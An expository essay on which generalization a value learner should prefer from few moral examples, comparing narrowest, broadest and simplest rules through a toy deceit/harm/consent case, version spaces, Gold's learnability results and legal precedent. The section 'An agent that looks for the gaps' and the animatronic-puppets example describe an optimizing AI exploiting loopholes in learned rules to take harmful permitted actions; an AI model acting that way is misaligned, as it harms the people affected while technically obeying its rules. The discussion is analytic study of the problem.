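# Which generalization a value learner should prefer when it has only a few moral examples

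## Why a few moral examples do not fix a rule

A value learner is a system that works out from examples what people value or permit, then applies what it learned to new cases. AI researchers became interested in such systems because writing values down by hand works poorly. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to spotting cats in a video. Nobody can write a formal test for a cat, but programmers can build a system that learns from labelled pictures, and a similar approach might work for telling good outcomes from bad ones.

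A moral example can be an act with a verdict attached, a choice that shows what someone cares about, or a demonstration that developers use in training. Verdicts are the easiest kind to reason about. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model Delphi learned from verdicts, using 1.7 million annotations from a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most teachers have far fewer examples. Whether there are many examples or few, they fit more than one rule, and those rules give different answers in new cases, so the learner needs a way to choose among them.

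### Three judged acts

The difficulty appears in a very small case where every act has three yes-or-no features: whether the agent deceives someone, whether the act harms someone, and whether the person affected consents. "Harm" here covers any injury, including a surgeon's cut.

Suppose the learner receives verdicts on three acts. In act A, a seller lies about a car's faulty brakes, and the buyer, who never agreed to the risk, is injured. In act B, a man agrees to let his friends play a hoax on him, and the hoax injures him. In act C, someone borrows a ladder with the owner's permission. The verdict is "wrong" for A and B and "permitted" for C.

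"Do not deceive", "do not harm" and "do not harm by deceiving" all fit the three verdicts. The last rule condemns an act only when deceit and harm occur together. The table gives each rule's verdict on all eight possible kinds of act.

| Act | Deceit | Harm | Consent | "Do not deceive" | "Do not harm" | "Do not harm by deceiving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie about brakes | yes | yes | no | wrong | wrong | wrong |
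| B: hoax with consent | yes | yes | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C: borrowed ladder | no | no | yes | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| White lie | yes | no | no | wrong | permitted | permitted |
| Card trick on a volunteer | yes | no | yes | wrong | permitted | permitted |
| Open shove in a queue | no | yes | no | permitted | wrong | permitted |
| Surgery with consent | no | yes | yes | permitted | wrong | permitted |
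| Moving a neighbour's bin unasked | no | no | no | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Three learners could judge every example correctly and still disagree about the white lie and the surgery. A learner that settled on "do not deceive" would condemn the lie and allow the surgery, one that settled on "do not harm" would allow the lie and condemn the surgery, and one that settled on "do not harm by deceiving" would allow both.

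Act B rules out "do not harm people without their consent", because the man consented and the verdict was still "wrong". It does not rule out a slightly longer rule, that harm is wrong when it comes through deceit or without consent. The three rules in the table are only a convenient shortlist, and many people would find this longer rule more sensible than any of them, since it forbids the shove and allows the surgery. None of the three does both, because none mentions consent.

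Three of the eight kinds of act have verdicts and five do not. If the learner is willing to consider any rule, it can fill in those five in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the full list of rules that fit the examples has 32 entries. For any unseen act, such as the white lie, 16 of these rules condemn it and 16 permit it. The same is true of the moved bin, on which the shortlist agreed. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* gives the general count for m yes-or-no features, where a rule has to settle 2ᵐ cases and n distinct examples settle n of them, leaving the rest free.

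Collecting examples of every kind of act is not a practical way to solve this problem. Twenty-one yes-or-no features yield 2,097,152 kinds of act, so Delphi's 1.7 million annotations could not cover them all even if each concerned a different kind. When two rules both fit the examples, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one to the other. Without an inductive bias, the examples imply no verdict on an unseen case.

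### Between the examples and away from them

Geometry gives one way to distinguish harder new cases from easier ones. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats each example as a point in space. Interpolation means estimating a value inside the convex hull of the examples, which for three points is the triangle they form. Extrapolation means estimating a value outside the hull but still on the line or plane through the examples. Hyperpolation is Ord's term for estimating a value outside that line or plane.

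Ord's definitions concern numerical functions, but they can be applied to the acts if 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. In the order deceit, harm, consent, A is (1,1,0), B is (1,1,1) and C is (0,0,1). No other kind of act lies inside their triangle. The plane through them contains every point where deceit equals harm, and the only unseen act on it is the moved bin at (0,0,0), which is A − B + C. The remaining four acts lie off the plane, and they are the same four on which the shortlisted rules disagree. This is because deceit and harm were always both present or both absent in the examples, and each rule is a different guess about acts that involve only one of them.

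*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines extrapolation differently, as prediction on any point outside the convex hull of the training data. It concludes that a model's performance on new data depends less on that boundary than researchers had thought. A broken correlation therefore seems a better warning sign here than whether a point lies outside the hull.

Correlations of this kind do break. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation* that a police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. They call this breakdown of correlations between features "model splintering", and call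 extending a value safely beyond it "value extrapolation". Soares worries about a similar case in which the learner sees real happy people rated high and real suffering people rated low. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system could satisfy that by building animatronic puppets.

A single feature can also turn out to be two. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of consent, where a system may obtain explicit approval from people whose choice it has manipulated. A learner whose examples never separated approval from free choice cannot tell which one mattered. Act B already raises this problem slightly, because the man agreed to a hoax but may not have agreed to that particular one.

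Hyperpolation can still work in some cases. Ord gives the example of the curve √(x² + 1), which looks somewhat arbitrary until it is seen as the slice at y = 1 through the cone √(x² + y²). The cone is simpler, so someone who had seen only the slice could make a good guess at the rest. With the three acts, simplicity does not help a learner choose between "do not deceive" and "do not harm". Swapping the deceit and harm columns of the table leaves A, B and C unchanged but turns each rule into the other, so a learner that treats the two features alike has no reason to prefer either rule. Only information from outside the examples can break the tie, much as people who guess what comes next after a photograph of autumn leaves rely on knowing that leaves fall.

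### The value generalization problem

Human values raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls it the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it. Let V be the function that gives the value to a person of each outcome they care about. The person can only ever communicate a subset of V, called S. A learner's estimate can match V everywhere on S and be wrong anywhere else.

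This differs from the better-known problem that one piece of behaviour fits many values. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Knowing more about Ben's tastes and beliefs helps a learner decide between these explanations, but it does not help with scorpions, because even a learner that interprets all of Ben's behaviour correctly has no evidence about them. The three acts isolate this second problem because the learner is given the verdicts directly and can trust them.

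Statistics about other people can make up for some of the missing examples. Spotify, for instance, predicts fairly well whether listeners will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach scales, because many values depend on personal circumstances with few precedents in the population, and an outcome that has never happened has no precedents at all. The problem also gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system that could cause unprecedented catastrophes needs to predict correctly how people would value them.

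His answer is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens health, and people value health. In his formula the value of an outcome o is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where r(o) is its worth for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the probability of a further outcome x, multiplied by how much the person prefers x to its absence.

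This seems right about scorpions, and it handles a large class of cases that looked hopeless, but it helps less with the three acts. On this account, the badness of a deception is r(deceit) plus its impact through harm, and in A and B either term could explain the verdict. A white lie doesn't change the probability of harm, so the impact term is zero and the verdict depends entirely on r(deceit), which the examples don't determine. Inferring one value from another works when the learner already knows which values are basic, but that is what the learner has to find out here.

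### What follows from underdetermination

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it cannot settle the choice between that theory and its rivals, but some forms of this problem are much more serious than others. Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* considers rival moral theories that might agree on every verdict and still explain those verdicts differently. More examples could never decide between such theories. The three acts present a milder problem, which the book's chapter *Underdetermination in Science* would class as transient because further evidence can end it. Verdicts on the white lie and the surgery would pick out one rule from the shortlist or show that none of them was right. Five more verdicts would cut the 32 rules to one.

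The same chapter also distinguishes theories that entail the same data from theories that the data support equally well. A creationist can say that God made the earth in 4004 BCE complete with old-looking fossils. This theory entails the fossils we find, but hardly any geologist would call it as well supported as the standard account. Likewise, "an act is wrong only if it involves brakes or a hoax" fits A, B and C, but nobody would take it seriously. Rules that fit all the examples can still differ greatly in plausibility.

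Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) argues from underdetermination that social and ethical values enter into the inferences of machine-learning programs themselves, not just their data and uses. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2026) accepts much of this argument but considers it too hasty. Underdetermination does show that every learner needs restrictive assumptions. The "no-free-lunch" theorems make this precise by showing that for any learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will, with high probability, do badly. No starting point is universal, so the data alone cannot determine what a learner should infer.

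Concluding that all hypotheses are equally accurate requires the further assumption that every possible situation is equally likely. Sterkenburg objects that this assumes the world to be unlearnable. For example, a learner that weights all 32 rules equally puts the chance that a white lie is wrong at one half, the same as before it saw any examples, and no verdict on other acts will ever change that. This learner makes the very strong assumption that moral verdicts have no pattern, even though it is sometimes described as unbiased.

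A designer can fill the gap with a bias chosen because it seems true of the subject, so a social or ethical value need not fill it. Sterkenburg gives the example of an early network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers built in the knowledge that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere in it. He grants that convenience and the amount of computation required also influenced the design, and that social and ethical considerations plausibly enter when one looks at a whole project.

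Because a value learner studies values, its factual assumptions can be confused with value judgements. "People mind injuries more than fibs" is a claim about people that can be true or false, and a learner can rely on it without anyone having endorsed the attitude. This defence of relying on such claims works better when the aim is to predict what particular people value than to find out what is right, because there is no agreed way to check what is right.

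### Ways of choosing, and what "prefer" means

Four policies cover most of the options. A learner can take the narrowest rule, which condemns as few kinds of act as the examples allow. On the shortlist, that means only harm by deceit. It can take the broadest rule, which condemns as many kinds as the examples allow, including white lies, surgery or both. It can take the simplest rule, the one with the shortest statement. Or it can weight the rules, which means it keeps all those that fit, gives each a probability, and uses them all to reach a verdict.

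Saying that a learner should prefer one rule can mean that the rule is more likely to be correct, or that acting on it would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. People often confuse these two claims, which can favor different rules. Johnson gives the example of an image classifier that distinguishes human shapes from others. An error rate that nobody would mind in a system that switches on an office light would be intolerable in a self-driving car, even if the evidence about the shapes is the same in both.

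Suppose a learner is 90% confident that white lies are permissible. It should then favour rules that permit them when judging which rule is correct. But if wrongly allowing a white lie is more than nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding one, it does better on average to forbid them. In other cases, wrongly forbidding an act may well be the worse mistake, as when a system treats surgery as a forbidden harm and leaves a patient untreated.

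## The narrowest and the broadest rules that fit the examples

A learner can derive the three rules on the shortlist mechanically. It fixes in advance what form a rule may take, considers every rule of that form, and discards those that get an example wrong. The remaining rules make up the version space. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a procedure that always finds every rule consistent with a set of examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. The narrowest and broadest rules in the version space matter because together they determine all the others, and because they are two obvious choices for a learner that must choose one rule.

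### Candidate elimination on the three acts

The concept to learn is "wrong act", so A and B are positive examples and C is a negative one. ("Positive" means only that the concept applies.) Suppose every rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold for the rule to condemn an act. For each of deceit, harm and consent, a rule can require the feature, require its absence or ignore it, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. The rule that ignores all three features condemns every act. Adding the empty rule, which condemns nothing, makes 28.

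Some of these rules are broader than others. Write h(x) = 1 when rule h condemns act x. Then

$$h_j \geq h_k \iff \text{for every act } x,\; h_k(x) = 1 \text{ implies } h_j(x) = 1$$

One rule is at least as general as another if it forbids everything the other forbids. "Do not deceive" is more general than "do not harm by deceiving". Neither "do not deceive" nor "do not harm" is more general than the other, because each forbids acts that the other allows.

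Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes an algorithm called candidate elimination that uses this ordering. The learner stores only the most specific rules in the version space, called S, and the most general ones, called G. A positive example can make S more general, and a negative example can make G more specific.

| Stage | Narrowest rules (S) | Broadest rules (G) | Rules left |
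|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing is wrong | everything is wrong | 28 |
| After A (wrong) | deceit, harm and no consent | everything is wrong | 8 |
| After B (wrong) | deceit and harm | everything is wrong | 4 |
| After C (permitted) | deceit and harm | deceit; harm | 3 |

Act A refutes the empty rule, so the learner moves to the narrowest rule that condemns A, which requires all three of A's features. Eight rules survive because a rule that condemns A can either require or ignore each feature. Act B is also wrong and differs from A only in consent, so only the four rules that don't mention consent survive.

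Act C refutes "everything is wrong", so the learner has to add a condition that C doesn't meet. That condition could be deceit, harm, or the absence of consent. But a rule that condemns only acts without consent would wrongly permit B, so the learner discards it. The remaining rules are "deceives and harms", "deceives" and "harms".

The chapter proves that the version space consists of S, G and everything between them. Every surviving rule therefore forbids a new act if every rule in S does, and no surviving rule forbids it if no rule in G does. No rule in G forbids moving the bin, so the learner can permit it without deciding which rule is right. The other four unseen acts, on which the shortlisted rules already differed, fall between the two boundaries, so half of the eight possible acts are contested.

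The verdict on the bin is somewhat suspect, because 32 of the 256 (2⁸) possible rules fit the examples, and those 32 split evenly on it. The surviving conjunctions agree only because the learner was limited to conjunctions, which excluded the other 228 rules. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls this a language bias, which limits the rules a learner can express. A preference bias instead ranks the rules without excluding any. Mitchell's chapter gives a more extreme example, in which a learner uses six facts about the weather to predict whether a man called Aldo will enjoy his water sport. There are 96 kinds of day and about 8 × 10²⁸ possible rules, of which only 973 can be expressed as conjunctions.

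### What the narrowest and broadest rules condemn

The narrowest surviving rule, "do not harm by deceiving", condemns two of the eight kinds of act. It permits the open shove and any other open assault, including armed robbery that involves no deception. This is surprising for a rule learned from two examples of people getting hurt. The learner reached the rule by keeping every condition that the wrong acts had in common.

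No single rule is the broadest, because "do not deceive" and "do not harm" each condemn four kinds of act and neither contains the other. To be as broad as possible, a learner can pick one of them arbitrarily or forbid whatever either one forbids. The second policy condemns six kinds of act, including the card trick and the consensual surgery. But "wrong if it deceives or harms" is not a conjunction, so this learner's language cannot express it. The policy may be a sensible precaution under doubt, but it is not a belief about which rule is correct.

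This lopsidedness holds for pure conjunctions in general. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, note that the narrow boundary never holds more than one rule, while the broad boundary can grow to hold many. Mitchell's chapter cites a result by Haussler that the broad boundary can grow exponentially with the number of examples. A learner told to take the broadest rule in this language will therefore usually have to choose among several, whereas there is only one narrowest rule.

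Choosing a rule is a separate step from finding the version space. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) give the learner a preference function for this step and ask how many examples a teacher needs to lead it to the right rule. The policies on the toy problem also differ in how many examples it takes to correct them. If the learner holds the narrowest rule and the truth is "do not deceive", it needs one more verdict, that the white lie is wrong. If it forbids whatever either broad rule forbids and the truth is the narrow rule, it needs two more verdicts, such as that the white lie is permitted and that the open shove is too. The type of example matters more than the number, because examples of wrong acts can correct a prohibition that is too narrow, but only examples of permitted acts can correct one that is too broad.

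### Narrow prohibitions and narrow permissions

In the toy problem, preferring the narrowest rule produced the most permissive of the rules that fit the examples, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. The learner was generalizing from wrong acts, and a narrow concept of wrongness leaves many acts permitted.

The same learner can study "permitted act" instead. Now C is the positive example, and A and B are negative ones. Eight conjunctions cover C, but "everything is permitted" and "acts with consent are permitted" both wrongly cover B, so six remain. The narrowest permits an act only if it involves consent, no deceit and no harm. Of the eight kinds of act, it permits only the borrowed ladder and forbids even moving a neighbour's bin unasked. Of the two broadest rules, one permits every act without deceit and the other permits every act without harm.

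| Policy | Kinds of act condemned | White lie | Open shove | Surgery with consent | Moved bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest prohibition | 2 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| "Do not deceive" | 4 | wrong | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| "Do not harm" | 4 | permitted | wrong | wrong | permitted |
| Forbid what either of these forbids | 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | permitted |
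| Narrowest permission | 7 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A learner that permits any act allowed by either of the two broad permissions would condemn only acts that involve both deceit and harm, which is exactly what the narrowest prohibition does. The broadest reading of the permitted acts and the narrowest reading of the wrong acts therefore give the same policy, so someone who recommends "minimal generalization" has not yet said whether the system should do more or less.

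The switch also changes what the learner regards as settled, even though the three examples stay the same. All three surviving prohibitions allow the moved bin, but the six surviving permissions give conflicting verdicts on it and on the other four unseen acts. The negation of a conjunction is usually not a conjunction, so a language that makes prohibitions simple to state makes the matching permissions hard to state, and vice versa. A designer's choice to list wrong acts rather than permitted ones therefore affects what the system will do in new cases.

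Aineto and Scala apply the permission version to planning, where a program learns from demonstrations which conditions an action needs to work. The narrowest version allows an action only when every condition shared by all its successful demonstrations holds. They call the resulting model sound, meaning that any plan it produces will work in reality, but it often rejects other plans that would have worked. The broadest version allows an action unless a failure has ruled it out. Its plans may fail, but if a working plan exists, the model will contain one. They recommend keeping both models because together they help the planner reason better early in learning. If even the broadest model has no plan, the planner can stop looking.

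Their guarantees assume that the program sees the full state of the world, that no demonstration is mislabelled and that the true conditions form a conjunction. Moral examples rarely meet any of these assumptions, but the same basic reasoning applies. A narrow permission learned from correct examples doesn't allow wrong acts as long as the learner's language can express the true permission, but the learner will leave many permissible acts undone.

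### When every example is positive

The best-known argument for narrowness comes from the study of how anyone could learn a language. E. Mark Gold proposed a model of language learning in 1967, which *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys. In this model, a language is a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings and names a candidate language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually names the correct language and never changes its answer afterward. Gold studied two kinds of sequence. A "text" eventually includes every string in the language and never includes any others. An "informant" eventually includes every possible string, each labeled as belonging to the language or not.

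The two differ because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, no positive example can contradict a guess that contains the true language and more besides, while a guess that is too small eventually meets a counterexample. In the toy problem, suppose the teacher presents only wrong acts. If the truth is "do not harm by deceiving" and the learner has guessed "do not deceive", every example will involve deceit, so the learner will get every example right but will never learn that it is wrong about white lies. If the truth is "do not deceive" and the learner has guessed the narrower rule, the first white lie the teacher condemns will expose the mistake.

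Gold proved that this asymmetry makes some collections of languages unlearnable from text. Suppose there are infinitely many possible lies, and the true rule is either that all of them are wrong or that only those on some finite list are wrong, where any finite list is possible. A learner that always guesses the list of lies it has seen so far will eventually be right if the true rule is a list, but if all lies are wrong it will keep revising its guess forever. A learner that at some point switches to "all lies are wrong" will never see an example that corrects it if the true list contains only the lies it has already seen. No policy for when to switch works in every case. An informant would solve this problem by also giving the learner labelled examples of any permitted lies.

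Dana Angluin later found exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language must have a finite "telltale" set of its own strings that is not contained in any other language in the collection that is a proper subset of it. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can guess that language without risk of overgeneralizing. In the toy problem, the white lie and act B form a telltale for "do not deceive" because deceit is the only feature they share, so no narrower conjunction covers both.

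Linguists turned this into the subset principle, under which a learner should choose the smallest language that fits what it has heard. The principle was attractive because children seemed to learn to speak without anyone correcting their grammar. Johnson (2004) (not the Johnson of *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*) describes how people inferred that if children get no negative evidence, some innate ability must keep them from needing it. Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as the precise form of this argument, although they disagreed about what it showed. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone "now-contentious".

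Whether Gold's argument applies to a value learner depends on the kind of examples it gets. A corpus of crimes and complaints is close to a text of wrong acts, because hardly anyone writes down that borrowing a ladder was fine. Demonstrations of good conduct are close to a text of permitted acts. In both cases the asymmetry holds, and a rule that is too broad will stay wrong. But a learner that receives verdicts of both kinds, as with A, B and C, can correct either mistake, so Gold's argument gives it no reason to prefer the narrowest rule.

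The guarantee also doesn't cover how good the learner's guess is after two or three examples. The guarantee is only that, on the toy problem, a learner that always takes the narrowest conjunction that fits the examples will reach the right rule, provided that rule is a conjunction and the teacher eventually presents every kind of wrong act.

Learning to act may be easier than learning the whole rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) don't require the learner to identify the language, only to eventually produce new strings that all belong to it. They prove that a learner can do this from positive examples alone, even if an adversary chooses their order. An agent that has seen only permitted acts is often in a similar position, since it needs one permissible way to do its task and doesn't need to know every permissible act. However, their learner may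 have to retreat to ever "thinner" parts of the language to be sure of staying inside it. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) describes a later result showing that the obvious improvement, requiring the output to cover the full range of the language, makes the task as hard as identification. An agent built this way would eventually do nothing wrong, but it would confine itself to a small and perhaps shrinking set of acts.

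### Precedents that reach only stronger cases

Courts have their own version of narrowness. In the philosopher John Horty's "result model" of precedent, a past decision binds a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. *A fortiori* is the lawyers' name for this kind of argument. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states it as a pair of set inclusions. Let s be the facts of the precedent, s′ the facts of the new case, F⁺ the possible facts that favour the precedent's outcome and F⁻ those that count against it. The precedent applies when

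$$s \cap F^{+} \subseteq s' \cap F^{+} \quad \text{and} \quad s' \cap F^{-} \subseteq s \cap F^{-}$$

The new case must have everything that supported the old outcome, and nothing against it that the old case lacked.

To apply this to the three acts, a learner needs to know whether each feature counts towards "wrong" or "permitted". Suppose deceit and harm count towards "wrong" and consent counts towards "permitted". If B, a harmful hoax, is wrong even though the man consented, then A, a harmful deception without consent, must also be wrong, so the verdict on A adds nothing. The ladder case settles only cases that also have consent and involve neither deceit nor harm, so the moved bin is undecided again. Five kinds of act stay undecided, compared with four under the version space of prohibitions, so this approach is more cautious.

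This seems a reasonable way to treat precedents whose grounds nobody stated. When judges do state their grounds, a precedent can decide more cases. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out Horty's "reason model", in which each precedent includes a reason, a subset of the supporting facts that the judge considered enough to outweigh everything on the other side. If the judge in B gives harm alone as the reason, the judge has ranked harm above consent, and consistency requires condemning the surgery. If the reason is deceit alone, the card trick is wrong and the surgery remains undecided. If the reason is deceit and harm together, the precedent decides no more cases than it would without a stated reason.

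So choosing between the three surviving rules is very close to asking why B was wrong, and a teacher who answers that in a word or two gives the learner more than another verdict of the same kind would. But a bad reason can also do more damage than no reason. Few people would accept "harm outweighs consent" once they saw that it would condemn surgeons for operating on consenting patients.

### An agent that looks for the gaps

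The main argument against narrow prohibitions is that an agent with a goal chooses its own cases, so it can choose ones the prohibitions don't cover. In contrast, Gold's teacher keeps presenting examples whatever the learner guesses, and a court takes the cases that come to it.

Suppose the truth is "do not harm" and the agent follows the narrowest rule. That rule permits six kinds of act, two of which, the open shove and the surgery, are wrong. An agent that picked among the six at random would do wrong a third of the time, but one that wants to get to the front of a queue and finds that shoving is the quickest way will do wrong every time. This requires no malice or interest in the rule, because the agent simply takes the highest-ranked option that the rule permits. If the forbidden options were effective because they were harmful, the best permitted option will probably still be harmful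 but not deceitful. Similarly, when a tax statute bans one precisely described scheme, advisers design the nearest scheme that the wording doesn't cover.

More features make this worse. Imagine 21 yes-or-no features of which one, harm, is all that makes an act wrong, and suppose the other 20 vary independently, like coin tosses, across the examples. The narrowest conjunction keeps every feature that all the examples happen to share. After n examples of wrong acts, the expected number of irrelevant conditions still in the rule is

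$$20 \times \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

With three examples, the expected number of irrelevant conditions is five. A prohibition with five irrelevant conditions covers one wrong act in 32, and an agent can evade it by changing any one of them, such as the day of the week on which it acts. With ten examples, that number falls to about 0.04, and the chance that any irrelevant condition remains is about 4%.

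That is encouraging, since it suggests that varied examples will quickly correct a rule that is too narrow. But it depends on the features varying independently. Deceit and harm have occurred together in every example so far, and if that continues, a thousand more examples won't change the rule. The agent can still do one without the other, and it will whenever that is to its advantage.

The danger comes from what the learner wrongly allows, and a broad approval can cause it just as easily as a narrow prohibition. Soares's animatronic puppets, for example, exploit an overbroad idea of what is good. The argument therefore favours few and well-supported permissions, not broad rules in general. In the toy problem, this means either a broad prohibition or a narrow permission. The argument has much more force for a system that can search through thousands of plans than for one that sorts text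 into acceptable and unacceptable. The sorting system has no options to search through, so its errors are more like random ones.

### What breadth costs

A broad prohibition permits an optimizer fewer actions, and its mistakes are often easier to undo. If a broad rule makes a system refuse to perform a card trick, the volunteer can complain and someone can add a verdict, but if a narrow rule lets it shove people, the correction comes after the injury. A broad rule also treats the examples as evidence about other kinds of cases. A learner that hears about a faulty car and a hoax, and concludes that nothing is wrong unless it involves both deception and harm, seems to have misunderstood why it was given the examples.

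However, the broad policy quickly gets worse as acts are described in more detail. With A, B and C as the only examples, each feature on which A and B agree and C differs gives its own broadest rule. If there are k such features, a learner that forbids whatever any of these rules forbids will condemn all but one in 2ᵏ kinds of act. Here k is 2, so the learner condemns three quarters of them. It would not take much more detail to raise k to 6, and the learner would then condemn 63 out of 64. Hardly any of these prohibitions would have anything to do with morality. For example, the learner might forbid indoor acts because the brakes and the hoax were indoors and the ladder wasn't.

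Only examples of permitted acts keep the broadest rule from covering every act. Without the ladder example, the broadest rule that fits would still be "everything is wrong". Ordinary permissible conduct mostly goes unrecorded, so a learner that works from recorded wrongs is likely to have few examples of permitted acts.

Refusing isn't always safe or reversible either, as in the example of the untreated surgery patient. The case for a broad prohibition depends on inaction being a tolerable fallback, which is plausible for a shopping assistant but much less so for a system that runs an intensive care ward.

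Mitchell's chapter presents an algorithm called Find-S, which always outputs the narrowest rule, but says there is no clear reason to prefer that rule to the broadest one or to something in between. It does rank learners by how much they assume. A rote learner judges only cases it has already seen, which are three of the eight in the toy problem. A learner that answers only when every rule in the version space agrees judges four, those three and the moved bin. Find-S judges all eight because it assumes that no act belongs to the concept unless the examples and the language force that conclusion. This assumption is a closure principle, a default verdict for whatever the rules leave out.

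### When no rule survives

So far we have assumed that the true rule is a conjunction. Suppose the teacher gives two more verdicts that most people would endorse: the open shove is wrong, and surgery with consent is permitted.

The first verdict, that the shove is wrong, rules out "do not deceive" and "do not harm by deceiving", since both permit it. Only "do not harm" is left. S and G are now the same rule, so by the usual test the learner has finished, and it will condemn surgery and permit white lies without any sign of doubt. The verdict on surgery then refutes that rule, and no conjunction survives. If the surgery verdict comes first, two rules remain after it instead of one, but the shove then eliminates both. This happens because B and the shove have only harm in common, so any conjunction that condemns both also condemns everything harmful, including surgery.

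The collapse is visible, but the stage before it is more worrying, because the learner was most confident just when it had converged on a rule that most people would reject. Convergence shows that one rule in the language fits the examples, but the learner cannot tell from agreement among the surviving rules whether the language contains the right one.

Mitchell's chapter shows the same failure with three days that differ only in the weather. Aldo enjoys the sunny day and the cloudy day but not the rainy one. The learner considers only conjunctions, which can't express "sunny or cloudy", so no rule fits all three days. In *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a program learns which articles someone reads. Five examples leave two possible rules, both requiring that the article be about crime. If the person then read a single music article that wasn't about crime, the version space would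 be empty.

A wrong verdict has the same effect as a missing rule. Candidate elimination permanently discards a rule after one mismatch, so a single mislabelled example always eliminates the true rule. In the toy problem, the most likely error is the verdict on B, the consensual hoax. If the teacher was mistaken and the hoax was really permissible, the five verdicts, with B corrected, fit two conjunctions, "do not harm without consent" and "do not act without consent". The first is a sensible rule, and the learner discarded it at the second example. But dropping the verdict on the shove, or the one on surgery, would also bring back at least one rule. The learner can therefore infer from an empty version space that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the language or in one of three verdicts.

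If all five verdicts are right, the learner needs a richer language. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, propose one in which features act as weighted reasons. An act is forbidden if the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection, estimates the weights from cases with known verdicts. They compare their system with an earlier one called GenEth. For GenEth, experts named the ethically relevant features and judged a set of dilemmas, and a program derived general principles about which features matter more.

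This language can express rules that fit all five verdicts. Under one such rule, deceit and harm each count against an act, and consent cancels the weight of harm. The shove is then wrong and the surgery permitted, while the hoax remains wrong because of the deceit. This rule also makes white lies wrong. A longer rule, that harm is wrong when it comes through deceit or without consent, fits the verdicts equally well but permits white lies. With the added expressive power, the learner goes from having no rule that fits to again having too many.

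A language that can express all 256 rules always contains one that fits the teacher's verdicts, unless two verdicts contradict each other. Eight of its rules fit the five verdicts, and they split evenly on each of the white lie, the card trick and the moved bin. The narrowest of the eight condemns only the three kinds of act that the teacher condemned, while the broadest condemns everything except the two kinds that the teacher permitted. A learner that chose either would only repeat the teacher's verdicts and apply a default verdict to every other kind of act.

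## Preferring the simplest rule

A learner that can express every rule needs some reason, beyond fit, to take one over another. Many people would reach for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. One way to make this precise is to measure simplicity by description length, the number of symbols needed to state a rule in some fixed language. A simplicity prior then gives each rule a starting weight that falls as its description gets longer. In the standard version, a rule h that takes L(h) binary digits, or bits, to state gets the weight

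$$w(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$$

so each extra bit halves the weight.

### Counting conditions

In the toy problem, the number of conditions in a rule is a rough stand-in for its length. "Do not deceive" and "do not harm" have one condition each and get a weight of 1/2. "Do not harm by deceiving" has two and gets 1/4. All three fit the examples perfectly, so the learner just rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

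Of these rules, only "do not deceive" condemns a white lie, so the learner puts the chance that a white lie is wrong at 0.4. The card trick, the open shove and the surgery also come out at 0.4. The learner can't name a single simplest rule, because two rules tie, and those two disagree on all four contested acts. A harsher penalty for length doesn't break the tie. A condition requires the presence or absence of one of three features, so there are six options, and specifying one takes about 2.6 bits. Penalizing the longer rule by that amount lowers its probability to 1/13, but the other two still tie at 6/13 each.

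The prior favors broader rules, because a conjunction with fewer conditions covers more acts. "Everything is wrong" has no conditions, so it is the most probable rule after acts A and B, with a probability of 4/9.

This can also happen in a richer language. When the teacher added that the shove is wrong and the surgery permitted, no conjunction fitted all five verdicts. If the learner may also use "or", the shortest rule that fits them is "do not deceive or act without consent", which has two conditions. It is also the broadest rule that fits, and it forbids white lies, card tricks and moving a neighbour's bin unasked. The rule many people would find more sensible, that harm is wrong when it comes through deceit or without consent, has three conditions.

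### Short in which language?

If the learner's language had a single word for harming someone by deceit, as English has "murder" for one kind of killing, the rule "Do not harm by deceiving" would have one condition. Each of the three rules would then get a probability of one third. The learner's probability that a white lie is wrong would drop from 0.40 to 0.33, even though it had no new evidence about white lies.

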